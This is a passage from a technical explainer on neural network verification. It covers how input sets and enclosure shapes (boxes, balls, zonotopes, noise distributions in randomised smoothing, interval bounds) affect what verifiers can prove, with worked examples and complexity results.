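# How the Shape of Uncertainty Sets Affects Neural Network Verification Claims

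## What a verification claim says and where sets enter it

Neural network verification is a branch of formal methods. It aims to prove mathematically that a trained network gives an acceptable output for every input in a stated set. Testing tries inputs one at a time, so it can find errors but cannot rule them out. A set such as "all images within a small distance of this photograph" has far too many members to try individually, so a proof has to cover them all at once.

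Engineers want proofs like those in *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), an early success. The paper studied 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft and proved, for example, that the advice is always "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away. "Far enough away" describes a set of inputs, and "clear of conflict" describes a set of outputs. Most verifiers compute intermediate sets to get from one to the other, and these need a manageable shape, such as a box, a polytope or an ellipsoid. The choice of shape affects what the proof covers, whether it succeeds, and how long it takes.

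### The form of the claim

A feedforward network passes a vector through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases) and applies an activation function to every coordinate:

$$z_0 = x, \qquad z_i = \sigma(W_i z_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad f(x) = z_n.$$

In a ReLU network the activation function is $\max(0, z)$, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The last layer usually has no activation. Such a network is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space is divided into finitely many regions with flat sides, and $f$ is affine (a linear map plus a constant) on each region.

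A verification claim about $f$ needs two sets. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2020), in their survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, write it as

$$x \in \mathcal{X} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \in \mathcal{Y}.$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the input set and $\mathcal{Y}$, the output property, is the set of acceptable outputs. In the most common case, local robustness of a classifier, $\mathcal{X}$ contains every point within distance $\epsilon$ of one example $x_0$, and $\mathcal{Y}$ contains every output in which the desired label scores higher than all others.

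Nobody can write down the set of all images that show a dog, and Bollig remarks in *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Verifiers therefore prove properties that a formula can express, but these do not establish that the network identifies dogs correctly. Examples include robustness, a loan decision ignoring the applicant's gender, and a small network always picking the same class as the large one it replaces. The loan property compares two inputs, but it fits the same form if one runs two copies of the network side by side.

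### A network small enough to solve by hand

Take two inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, each anywhere in $[-1, 1]$, and let

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 + h_2.$$

Over the square input set, $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ both range from $-2$ to $2$, so both neurons are unstable, meaning the input to each ReLU can have either sign. The diagonals of the square divide it into four triangles that meet at the origin, one for each of the four sign patterns.

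| $x_1+x_2$ | $x_1-x_2$ | Triangle | Formula for $y$ | Range of $y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | right: (0,0), (1,1), (1,−1) | $2x_1$ | 0 to 2 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | top: (0,0), (1,1), (−1,1) | $x_1+x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | bottom: (0,0), (1,−1), (−1,−1) | $x_1-x_2$ | 0 to 2 |
| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | left: (0,0), (−1,1), (−1,−1) | $0$ | 0 |

An affine function on a triangle takes its largest and smallest values at the corners, so the last column needs only three evaluations per row. Combining the rows gives the exact range of $y$, which is $[0, 2]$, and $y$ equals 2 along the whole right-hand edge of the square.

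The interval $[0, 2]$ is the reachable set, the set of outputs the input set can actually produce. Later sections bound $y$ with boxes, zonotopes and other sets, and compare each bound with $[0, 2]$.

### Enclosures and the three verdicts

In a network with thousands of neurons, the reachable set can be a union of a very large number of pieces. Many verifiers therefore compute an enclosure instead, which is a simpler set guaranteed to contain the reachable set. The part of the enclosure outside the reachable set is conservatism. If the whole enclosure lies inside $\mathcal{Y}$, then so does the reachable set, and the claim holds.

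An enclosure that extends outside the acceptable set does not prove that the property is false. Suppose the property is $y \le 2.5$ and a verifier has found the enclosure $[0, 3]$. The property is true, but the proof fails because the enclosure includes values between 2.5 and 3 that no input produces. If the property is instead $y \le 1.5$, the same enclosure still extends outside the acceptable set, but now the property is false, because the input $(1, 0)$ gives $y = 2$. The enclosure alone cannot distinguish these cases, so the right verdict at this stage is "unknown" in both. That verdict reflects how loose the verifier's enclosure is and does not show that the network is dangerous.

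A verifier can also answer "verified", meaning it has a proof, or "falsified", meaning it has a counterexample, which is an input in $\mathcal{X}$ whose output lies outside $\mathcal{Y}$. A verifier is sound if it never reports "verified" for a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a yes or a no. Soundness alone is not enough to make a verifier useful, since a program that always answers "unknown" is sound, so it also matters how often a sound but incomplete verifier reaches an answer. For ReLU networks, a complete verifier is possible in principle. Bollig translates the network into linear real arithmetic, a logic in which an algorithm can decide whether any statement is true.

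Older results need careful reading because the meaning of "violated" varies. Liu and colleagues let a solver report "violated" as soon as its enclosure leaves $\mathcal{Y}$, and they point out that the property may still hold. Current practice is stricter. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules of the field's annual contest. A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150 points. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce the input, and the organisers run that input through the network themselves.

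A counterexample is therefore easier to check than a "verified" verdict, because anyone with a copy of the network can test it quickly. For most of the contest's instances, nobody knows the true answer in advance, so under this rule a mistaken "verified" is detected only if another tool finds a counterexample.

### Three jobs for a set

A set can do three quite different jobs in this field, and its shape matters for a different reason in each.

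The input set is part of a verification claim, so changing the set's shape changes what is proved. A box around an image lets every pixel vary independently up to some limit, while a round ball caps the total change, so a proof for one does not automatically hold for the other. A proof also holds for every subset of the input set, but it gives no assurance about points outside the set. Whether the set is the right one depends on the inputs the network will receive in use, which the verifier cannot determine.

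A verifier computes with enclosures. Their shape affects whether it can prove a claim and how much computation it needs, but not what the claim means. If one sound verifier uses boxes and another uses polytopes, and both report "verified" for the same $\mathcal{X}$ and $\mathcal{Y}$, they have proved the same statement.

To build a conformal set, an analyst runs the system on a number of examples, records the results, and chooses a set large enough to contain a new result with some stated probability, say 95%, called the coverage. The coverage comes from the calibration, while the shape affects how large, and so how informative, the set is. Coverage applies to new samples from the same source, and some of them can fall outside the set. In the small network above, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and uniform on $[-1, 1]$, the interval $[0, 1.81]$ contains $y$ about 95% of the time. Every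 value in this interval satisfies $y \le 1.9$, but the property is false for the network because some inputs give a larger $y$.

### What a verifier has to do with a set

*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) describes a verifier of the common layer-by-layer kind. It starts with the input set and, at each layer, computes a set that contains everything the layer could produce from the previous set. The method is sound as long as every step keeps all the true values, because the final set then contains every output the network could produce. The shape used for these sets has to support three operations.

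The verifier must apply an affine map, which turns a set $\mathcal{S}$ into $W\mathcal{S} + b$. This step is exact for zonotopes, the shape that Koller and colleagues use, but generally not for boxes. A box rotated by 45 degrees no longer has sides along the axes, so the verifier has to enclose it in a larger box that does.

The verifier must also apply ReLU, which sets negative coordinates to zero. This flattens part of the set onto an axis, and the result is often not convex. A verifier that requires convex sets must then enclose the result in one, which usually adds some conservatism even when the affine step was exact. Koller and colleagues replace the activation function with a straight line and add an interval wide enough to cover the error.

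At the end the verifier must find the largest value in a given direction. An output property with flat sides is a list of conditions of the form $c^\top y \le d$, so the verifier computes

$$\max_{y \in \mathcal{E}} \; c^\top y$$

over the final enclosure $\mathcal{E}$ and compares the result with $d$. In a robustness claim for a classifier with ten labels there are nine such comparisons, one for each wrong label. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) reduces the whole task to this step: certification comes down to upper and lower bounds on the outputs, which the verifier reads off a convex set that contains them.

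When the comparison fails, the verifier of Koller and colleagues treats the result as inconclusive. It takes an extreme point of the enclosure, works out which input would correspond to it, and runs the real network on that input to check whether it is a counterexample. If it isn't, the verifier splits the input set and repeats the process on each piece.

### How hard an exact answer is

The hand calculation above is an instance of a general exact method, which splits the problem into cases according to whether each ReLU's input is positive or negative. Within each case the network is affine, so the problem becomes a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. However, the number of cases can reach $2^n$ for $n$ neurons. The small example had four cases, but each of the aircraft networks that Katz and colleagues studied has 300 ReLU neurons, and $2^{300}$ is about $10^{90}$.

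The problem is to decide whether some input in $\mathcal{X}$ leads to an unacceptable output. Katz and colleagues argued that no shortcut should be expected, because this problem is NP-complete. This means that it belongs to NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly, and that it is NP-hard, or at least as hard as every problem in NP.

The result was correct, but the published proof had gaps, which Sälzer and Lange repaired in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022). Katz and colleagues had used the bad input itself as the certificate without showing that such an input has a reasonably short description. Sälzer and Lange instead used the sign pattern, which records which neurons are active. Given that pattern, linear programming finds a bad input or shows that the pattern has none. To prove NP-hardness, they encoded 3-SAT,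 a standard problem about satisfying logical formulas, as a network, and fixed the step that forces real-valued inputs to behave like true and false. They also showed that the problem is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output.

A verification claim is the negation of that question (no input in $\mathcal{X}$ is bad), so deciding it is, strictly speaking, coNP-hard, the counterpart of NP-hard for negated questions. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves this for one hidden layer, one output and any input set that contains an open region, however small. Boxes, balls and full-dimensional polytopes all qualify, so none of the usual input shapes makes exact verification easy in the worst case.

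The theorem is about the worst case. It means that no algorithm settles every instance in polynomial time unless P = NP, which is still an open question. It does not mean that typical instances take exponential time. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem becomes polynomial if the number of ReLU neurons stays below a fixed bound. Katz and colleagues found that their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs, which cut the search space by an order of magnitude or more. Lance Fortnow writes more generally in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, that solvers may work well on the problems people care about even if P ≠ NP.

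Finer estimates of verification's running time have recently become less certain. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, consider a network with $d$ inputs, $\ell$ layers and at most $n$ neurons in each hidden layer. Such a network has at most on the order of $n^{(\ell-1)d}$ linear regions. (With $n = d = \ell = 2$ the formula gives four, the number of triangles in the example.) Checking every region is feasible for a shallow network with a handful of inputs, but not for images. Assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that 3-SAT needs exponential time, they showed that this enumeration is essentially the best possible method.

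The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) does not hold. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation that their AI models had found; Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives one of the algorithms. The optimality result has lost its premise, but that does not make it false, as Fortnow notes of such results in general in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). He adds that OpenAI's algorithm gives no speed-up for NP problems in general. In practice it does not speed up 3-SAT either, because it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, as Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. The NP-hardness of verification never depended on the hypothesis.

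Verifiers combine the two approaches in a method called branch and bound. They bound the output with an enclosure, which takes comparatively little computation, and split into cases only where the bound is too loose to decide. In the worst case, this still produces exponentially many cases. A tighter shape needs fewer splits, but each bound may take longer to compute.

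## The input set and which perturbations the claim covers

Someone has to choose the input set before a verifier can start. Operations researchers faced a similar choice decades earlier in robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must remain valid for every value the uncertain data could take. They called the set of those values the uncertainty set.

### Uncertainty sets in robust optimisation

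Suppose a factory's production plan $x$ must satisfy $a^\top x \le b$, where $a_j is the amount of a resource that one unit of product $j$ uses. The planner knows each coefficient only approximately, as $a_j = \bar a_j + \hat a_j u_j$, where $\bar a_j$ is the expected value, $\hat a_j$ is the largest deviation and $u_j$ is an unknown number between $-1$ and $1$. The plan's expected resource use must stay below $b$ by a margin that covers the worst $u$ in the uncertainty set, and the size of that margin depends on the set's shape.

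| Uncertainty set for $u$ | Margin the plan needs | Margin for 100 products with $\hat a_j \lvert x_j\rvert = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box: every $\lvert u_j\rvert \le 1$ | $\sum_j \hat a_j \lvert x_j\rvert$ | 100 |
| Ellipsoid: $\lVert u\rVert_2 \le \Omega$ | $\Omega\sqrt{\sum_j \hat a_j^2 x_j^2}$ | 30 (for $\Omega = 3$) |
| Budget: every $\lvert u_j\rvert \le 1$ and $\sum_j \lvert u_j\rvert \le \Gamma$ | sum of the $\Gamma$ largest $\hat a_j \lvert x_j\rvert$ | 30 (for $\Gamma = 30$) |

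The box corresponds to Allen Soyster's 1973 model, in which every coefficient can take its worst value at once. A plan that satisfies this model is safe for every value in the box, but it may be expensive, and sometimes no such plan exists. In the late 1990s, Aharon Ben-Tal and Arkadi Nemirovski proposed ellipsoids, which exclude the corners of the box, where all the errors are extreme together. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim's 2004 budgeted polytope also excludes the corners, and because its sides are flat, the problem remains a linear program.

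In the example, the ellipsoid and the budget both cut the margin from 100 to 30. If the errors are independent and symmetric around zero, the constraint then fails with probability at most $e^{-4.5}$, or about 1.1%. This bound may not hold if the errors are correlated. For example, if one bad batch of material pushes all 100 coefficients up together, the total can still exceed the expected value by 100. The same problem can arise with images, because a change in lighting affects every pixel at once.

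### Boxes and balls in many dimensions

Verification of image classifiers mostly uses two norm balls, ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance between two images is the largest change in any coordinate, so an ℓ∞ ball is a box. The ℓ2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and an ℓ2 ball is round. For an affine function with weights $w$, a perturbation of radius at most $\epsilon$ can raise the output by at most $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ in the ℓ∞ case and $\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_2$ in the ℓ2 case, where $\lVert w\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights.

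In the small network from the previous section, the first hidden neuron is $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$. It reaches 2 on the square $[-1,1]^2$, at the corner $(1,1)$, but only $\sqrt 2 \approx 1.41$ on the disc of radius 1, so the property $h_1 \le 1.5$ holds on the disc but not on the square. The output $y$ reaches 2 on both sets because both contain its worst input, $(1,0)$. Replacing a box with the ball inside it therefore lowers the worst-case value only if the worst inputs lie near the corners, outside the ball.

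In high dimensions, almost all of a box's volume is near its corners. A disc fills 78.5% of the square around it, but a 10-dimensional ball fills only about 0.25% of its bounding box. For a 32 × 32 colour image, which has 3,072 coordinates, the fraction is around $10^{-4390}$.

Distances show the practical effect more clearly than volumes. A common ℓ∞ radius for such images is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0 to 255 brightness scale. The corners of that box lie at ℓ2 distance $\sqrt{3072} \times 8/255 \approx 1.74$ from the centre. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, calculate that an ℓ2 change of 1.0 could alter one pixel by 255, 100 pixels by 25 or 1,000 pixels by 8. The ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0 therefore includes an image with one value completely changed, which lies outside the box, but excludes the box's corners, where all 3,072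 values change by 8.

A proof for one input set also holds for every subset of it. A proof for the ℓ2 ball of radius 1.74 would therefore cover the whole box, but a proof for the box covers an ℓ2 ball of radius only 0.031. Because these radii differ by a factor of about 55, converting a claim from one norm to the other usually makes it much weaker.

If a verifier cannot prove a property on a large set, the property may still hold on a smaller set inside it, as $h_1 \le 1.5$ does on the disc. A counterexample refutes the claim for every set that contains it, but does not show whether the claim holds for sets that exclude it.

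### From a camera movement to a box over pixels

Norm balls describe changes to pixel values, but engineers usually care about changes in the world. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the VNN-COMP contest, starts from a movement of a robot's camera. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its designers' description, in which the camera slides along one axis by, for example, 0.00001 metres, or turns about another by 0.00025 degrees, and a network must keep assigning the same one of 20 labels. The designers project a dense 3D point cloud of a room into the images the camera would see. The input set is the box bounded by each pixel's lowest and highest values over the movement.

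A single number fixes the camera's position, so the real images lie along a curve, but the box lets 5,376 pixel values vary independently. Suppose that as the camera moves, one pixel brightens from 0 to 1 while its neighbour darkens from 1 to 0, and their values always sum to 1. A property that requires the sum to stay below 1.5 then holds at every camera position but fails on the box, because the box around these images also contains $(1,1)$.

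A "verified" verdict on the box also applies to the camera movement, as long as the pixel bounds hold at every position in the range. A counterexample may not correspond to any camera position, since it only has to lie in the box. The range is also very small. If each box covers 0.00001 metres in either direction, a one-centimetre movement would take about 500 boxes end to end.

Some other benchmarks avoid the box over pixels by placing a generator, a network that produces images, in front of the classifier. In the contest's distribution-shift benchmark, the generator takes a handwritten digit and a short code that describes how to shear it, and the input set is a ball of these codes. This makes the pixels change together, but the claim covers only images the generator can produce, which may not be realistic sheared digits.

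The choice is easier when the inputs are physical quantities. In the contest's cersyve benchmark, the task is to verify safety certificates for control systems with two to six state variables, and the input set is the entire bounded state space. But a set defined in physical units can still be unrealistic. Another benchmark varies the electrical loads on a power grid, and its proposers acknowledge that the perturbation "does not exactly match physical laws".

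### Boxes around sentences

Every point in a box of pixel values is an image, but text is not continuous, so verification usually starts after an embedding model has turned each sentence into a vector. The input set is then a region of vectors, most of which correspond to no sentence. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, examined how the shape of this region affects how useful a proof is.

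They trained small classifiers for two tasks, recognising medical queries and recognising questions such as "Are you a robot?", which some laws require a chatbot to answer truthfully. The inputs were 30-dimensional sentence embeddings. The simplest input sets were cubes of a fixed size around each sentence's embedding. They also generated variants of each sentence, with typos, altered words or rephrasings, and used the smallest box containing the variants' embeddings. They first rotated the space so that its axes followed the main directions in which the data varied, which made the boxes tighter.

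For the original classifiers, the table below gives the share of input sets that ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, could prove, and the share of newly generated variants that fell inside any of the sets.

| Input sets | Robot questions: proved | Robot questions: variants inside | Medical queries: proved | Medical queries: variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.005$ | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
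| Cubes, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 0.00% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around variants | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |

The smallest cubes get excellent verification scores but give almost no protection. On the medical data, they contained just 10 of 11,209 new variants. The boxes around variants do better than the larger cubes, even when the boxes have more volume. The medical boxes had on average about 200 times the volume of those cubes, yet ERAN proved ten times as many boxes as cubes. A box, unlike a cube, can be narrow in directions where the classifier is sensitive and wide in directions where the sentence naturally varies.

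The last row needs some caution because the share of variants inside counts all the boxes, including those ERAN failed to prove. The new variants also came from the same kinds of edit that had shaped the boxes, which favours the boxes over the cubes. A later experiment counted only proved boxes. In its best configuration, which used classifiers trained to be robust on the boxes, the proved boxes contained 21.65% of the robot-question variants and 70.6% of the medical ones.

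Many of ERAN's failures were due to the verifier. On the larger medical cubes, with the same classifier and sets, the share proved rose from 5.00% with ERAN to 37.96% with Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex.

Casadio and colleagues also tried zonotopes, which are built by adding line segments and can slant where a box cannot. With the verifier CORA and a robustly trained medical classifier, zonotopes raised the share proved from 29.10% to 55.73%. Part of this increase reflects a smaller claim, because a zonotope that fits the variants more tightly covers a smaller region. The strongest complete verifiers did not accept zonotopes as input sets, so the researchers could not compare the shapes on those verifiers. The convex hull of the variants, the smallest convex set that contains them, would fit better still, but it takes too long to compute in high dimensions.

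Even a complete proof that the classifier labels every point in a box "asks about robot identity" doesn't show that every sentence in the box asks about it. Two annotators checked 50 rephrasings that a language model had produced from the robot data. One thought the original label was still correct for 78% of them, and the other for 70%. Across all the edited sentences they checked, they often disagreed about which ones had changed class.

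Casadio and colleagues then searched the boxes for sentences of the wrong class, and found them in at most 3 of 3,400 robot-question boxes and none of the 989 medical boxes. One of these sentences was "You a chump", an edited version of "Are you a chump?". These low counts are encouraging, but they are lower bounds because the search covered only edited versions of sentences already in the data. VNN-COMP's safeNLP benchmark consists of 1,080 boxes built this way. A tool's score on it measures how many boxes the tool can settle, not whether the sentences inside have the intended meaning.

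### Randomised smoothing

In randomised smoothing, the analyst chooses a noise distribution, and the region that the claim covers follows from it. The method takes any classifier $f$ and builds a new one, $g$, which returns the class that $f$ chooses most often when random noise is added to the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c \; P\big(f(x+\eta) = c\big), \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

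Suppose $f$ returns the most likely class with probability $p_A$ under this noise and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen and colleagues proved that $g$ keeps its answer for every change of ℓ2 length less than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function. With two classes this becomes $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, so $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p_A = 0.99$ give a radius of 1.16.

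The proof shows that, if only $p_A$ is known, the worst $f$ for a given change $\delta$ is a classifier whose boundary is a flat plane perpendicular to $\delta$. After the change, this classifier still returns the original class with probability $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \lVert\delta\rVert_2/\sigma)$, which stays above one half exactly when $\lVert\delta\rVert_2 < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. The condition depends only on the length of $\delta$ because this noise is the same in every direction, so the region is a ball. Cohen and colleagues also showed that no larger region is possible without more information about $f$.

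Because the proof assumes nothing about how $f$ works, the method scales to networks that were far too large for other verifiers in 2019. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 classes, the smoothed classifier $g$ was correct and certified on 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1.0 and 12% at radius 3.0. The larger radii need more noise, which reduced ordinary accuracy from 67% to 57% and then 44%. The claims cover only $g$, so $f$ may still be easy to fool.

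### How the noise shapes the certified region

Other noise distributions suit other norms, and *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan et al., 2020) works out which distribution best suits each norm. In the simplest case, the noise is spread evenly over a set $S$. Moving the input shifts $S$, and $f$ could behave differently on the part that $S$ newly covers. For a small move, the volume of that part is the length of the move times the area of the shadow of $S$ in that direction. A good noise set therefore has small shadows in the directions of the perturbations that the claim must cover.

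For the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes, the critical moves are along single axes, and the best noise set is a cube. In two dimensions, a square of area 1 has a shadow of length 1 along each axis, while a disc of the same area has a shadow of about 1.13. The noise and the certified region therefore need not have the same shape. Both are round for the ℓ2 norm, but cubic noise certifies an ℓ1 ball, which is a diamond in two dimensions.

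The optimality theorem applies to inputs that $g$ only just classifies correctly, but uniform noise over a cube also worked well in experiments. On ImageNet at ℓ1 radius 4, it certified 25% of test images, compared with 14% for the earlier method based on Laplace noise. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images, the figures were 18% and 3%.

Robustness is much harder to certify in the ℓ∞ norm. Yang and colleagues proved that methods of this kind cannot achieve useful accuracy at ℓ∞ radii above the order of $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of input coordinates. Gaussian noise reaches this limit up to a constant factor. An ℓ2 ball of radius 1.0 contains an ℓ∞ box of radius $1/\sqrt d$, which is 4.6/255 for a CIFAR-10 image and about 0.66/255, less than one brightness step per pixel, for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

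The limit applies to any noise distribution, even one that changes from input to input, but it assumes that the method uses only the label probabilities under noise. Yang and colleagues note that methods that use more information about $f$ could avoid the limit, though one existing algorithm that collects such information is 100 times slower. They proved the result for two classes and extended it to current multi-class methods, which compare only the top two labels. The limit does not apply to verifiers that analyse the network directly. Ladner and colleagues report that a convolutional network trained to be easy to verify reached 35.49% verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 8/255.

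Noise can also have a different spread $\sigma_i$ in each coordinate. Rescaling the coordinates makes the spreads equal, so with two classes the certified region is the ellipsoid $\sum_i (\delta_i/\sigma_i)^2 < \Phi^{-1}(p_A)^2$. *ANCER* (Eiras, 2021) chooses the spreads separately for each test input to make this region as large as possible. A single radius can't describe an ellipsoid, so Eiras calls one certificate better than another if its region contains the other's, and measures size by volume.

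*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) reports median certified volumes 706 orders of magnitude larger than ANCER's on CIFAR-10. This is an average factor of about 1.7 for each of the 3,072 dimensions. The method projects each image onto fewer dimensions before classifying it, so changes in a discarded direction have no effect and the certified region can extend far in that direction. A large volume may therefore be weak evidence of robustness to the changes an engineer is worried about. If neither of two regions contains the other, the larger one can still exclude the perturbation that matters.

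### What the confidence level covers

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so the analyst estimates it by sampling. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) describes the standard procedure. A first batch of noisy copies of the input identifies the most common class. A separate batch gives a lower bound on that class's probability through the Clopper–Pearson method, a standard confidence interval for proportions. If the bound exceeds one half, the procedure uses it in the radius formula. Otherwise, it abstains. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) still uses sampling and intervals of this kind.

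The usual settings are 100,000 samples and an error probability of $\alpha = 0.001$, which means a 0.1% chance of a false certificate, as *Certified Adversarial Robustness Within Multiple Perturbation Bounds* (2023) explains. The procedure is therefore not strictly sound. The full claim is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the random samples, $g$ gives the same answer at every point within the radius. The 0.1% is the chance that the sampling produced an invalid bound, not the share of perturbations for which the answer may change.

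The error probability applies to each input separately, so a test on 10,000 images could produce about 10 false certificates on average. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 noisy copies receive the same label, the lower bound on $p_A$ is about 0.99993, and the radius cannot exceed $3.81\sigma$. Setting $\alpha = 10^{-7}$ for each image is enough for 99.9% confidence that all 10,000 certificates are valid, and it lowers the maximum radius only slightly, to about $3.60\sigma$.

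The certificate applies to the exact $g$, but a deployed system can only estimate $g$'s output, again by sampling a finite number of noisy copies of the input, so each prediction has its own chance of error or abstention.

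## Intervals, which bound each coordinate separately

A box is the simplest enclosure a verifier can carry through a network. It consists of a lower and an upper bound for each neuron and doesn't capture how neurons vary together. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes these boxes layer by layer. Its bounds on an ordinary trained network are usually too loose to prove much, but the leading methods for training verifiable image classifiers rely on it.

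### The rules and what they cost

Describe a box by its centre $c$ and its radius $r$, where $r_j$ is how far coordinate $j$ can move in either direction. An affine layer turns this box into one with

$$c' = Wc + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. The rule uses absolute values because the coordinates of a box move independently, so in the worst case they all push the output the same way. For ReLU, the verifier takes the two ends of each interval, $l = c' - r'$ and $u = c' + r'$, and replaces them with $\max(0, l)$ and $\max(0, u)$.

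ReLU adds no conservatism to a box, because it acts on each coordinate separately and turns one interval into another. All the conservatism comes from enclosing each affine layer's output in a new box.

Each affine layer takes two matrix multiplications, one for the centre and one for the radius, so computing the bounds takes about as much arithmetic as running the network twice. In *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation*, Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff (2026) timed several methods on a small eight-layer network. IBP took 2.35 milliseconds. CROWN, which bounds each neuron with linear functions, took 53.8 milliseconds, and α-CROWN, which also optimises those functions, took 4,330 milliseconds.

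### The dependency problem

Suppose two neurons have the same value $x$, which lies in $[-1, 1]$, and the next layer subtracts one from the other. The result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives $[-1,1] - [-1,1] = [-2,2]$ because it doesn't track that the two neurons are equal, a limitation known as the dependency problem.

The same thing happens in the running example, $y = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on the square $[-1,1]^2$. Intervals correctly bound each hidden neuron by $[0,2]$. Adding the two bounds gives $[0,4]$, although the true range of $y$ is $[0,2]$. For $y$ to equal 4, both $h_1$ and $h_2$ would have to equal 2, but $h_1$ reaches 2 only at the corner $(1,1)$ and $h_2$ only at $(1,-1)$. The pairs $(h_1, h_2)$ that the network can produce fill a triangle, and the box around that triangle has twice its area.

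With this bound, a verifier cannot prove the true property $y \le 2.5$, but it can if it splits the input set. Cutting the range of $x_2$ into $k$ equal strips lowers the upper bound to $2 + 2/k$, so four strips are enough. Cutting the range of $x_1$ instead leaves the bound at 4, because the strip that contains $x_1 = 1$ still gives that value. Splitting is easy with two inputs, but an image has thousands, and a verifier can feasibly split only a few of them.

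The excess tends to build up with depth because each layer starts from the previous layer's oversized box. It can also build up over time in a feedback loop, where each output box becomes part of the next input.

### Functions that suit intervals

Intervals overestimate $y$ because the two hidden neurons peak at different inputs. If every term in a sum peaks at the same input, the interval for the sum is exact. Baader, Müller and colleagues used this to show that any non-decreasing piecewise linear function of one variable has a ReLU network on which intervals are exact (*Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, 2023). They build the network from ramps that rise from 0 to some height $\beta$ and then stay flat. Each ramp uses two ReLUs in sequence, one to cut off values below 0 and the other to cut off those above $\beta$.

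A more general theorem dates from 2020. As Baader and colleagues restate it, for any continuous function $f$ on a closed, bounded region and any error $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a finite ReLU network whose interval bounds on every box in the region are within $\varepsilon$ of the true minimum and maximum of $f$ on that box. Intervals can therefore be almost exact for a network built to suit them.

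No ReLU network computes $|x|$ in a way that makes intervals exact on every input range. Interval analysis of the obvious network, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, gives $[0,2]$ on $[-1,1]$ instead of $[0,1]$. The limit is stricter for functions of several variables, since even $\max(x_1, x_2)$, which never decreases in either input, has no network on which intervals are always exact.

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved a similar limit for classification. Their example has three points on a line, at $-2$, $0$ and $2$, with alternating labels, and each point's region extends a distance of 1 on either side. A ReLU network can classify all three regions correctly right up to the boundaries, but for every such network, at least one region contains an interval on which interval analysis fails to prove the label.

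This does not contradict the approximation theorem, because the regions in the three-point example touch. If there is a gap between them, the theorem guarantees that a suitable network exists, although it may have to be deep. Mirman and colleagues showed that for points spaced 2 apart with alternating labels, intervals cannot prove robustness at radius $\alpha$ for any network with one hidden layer once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points. At radius 0.5, that is nine points. Some one-hidden-layer network does classify these points robustly, but intervals cannot prove that it does.

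This happens because the network's output has to zigzag, and each bend requires a neuron that stays active from that point on. The slopes of these neurons largely cancel in the true output, but interval arithmetic adds their absolute values, so the bounds widen along the line until they include both labels.

### Why existence does not help a trained network

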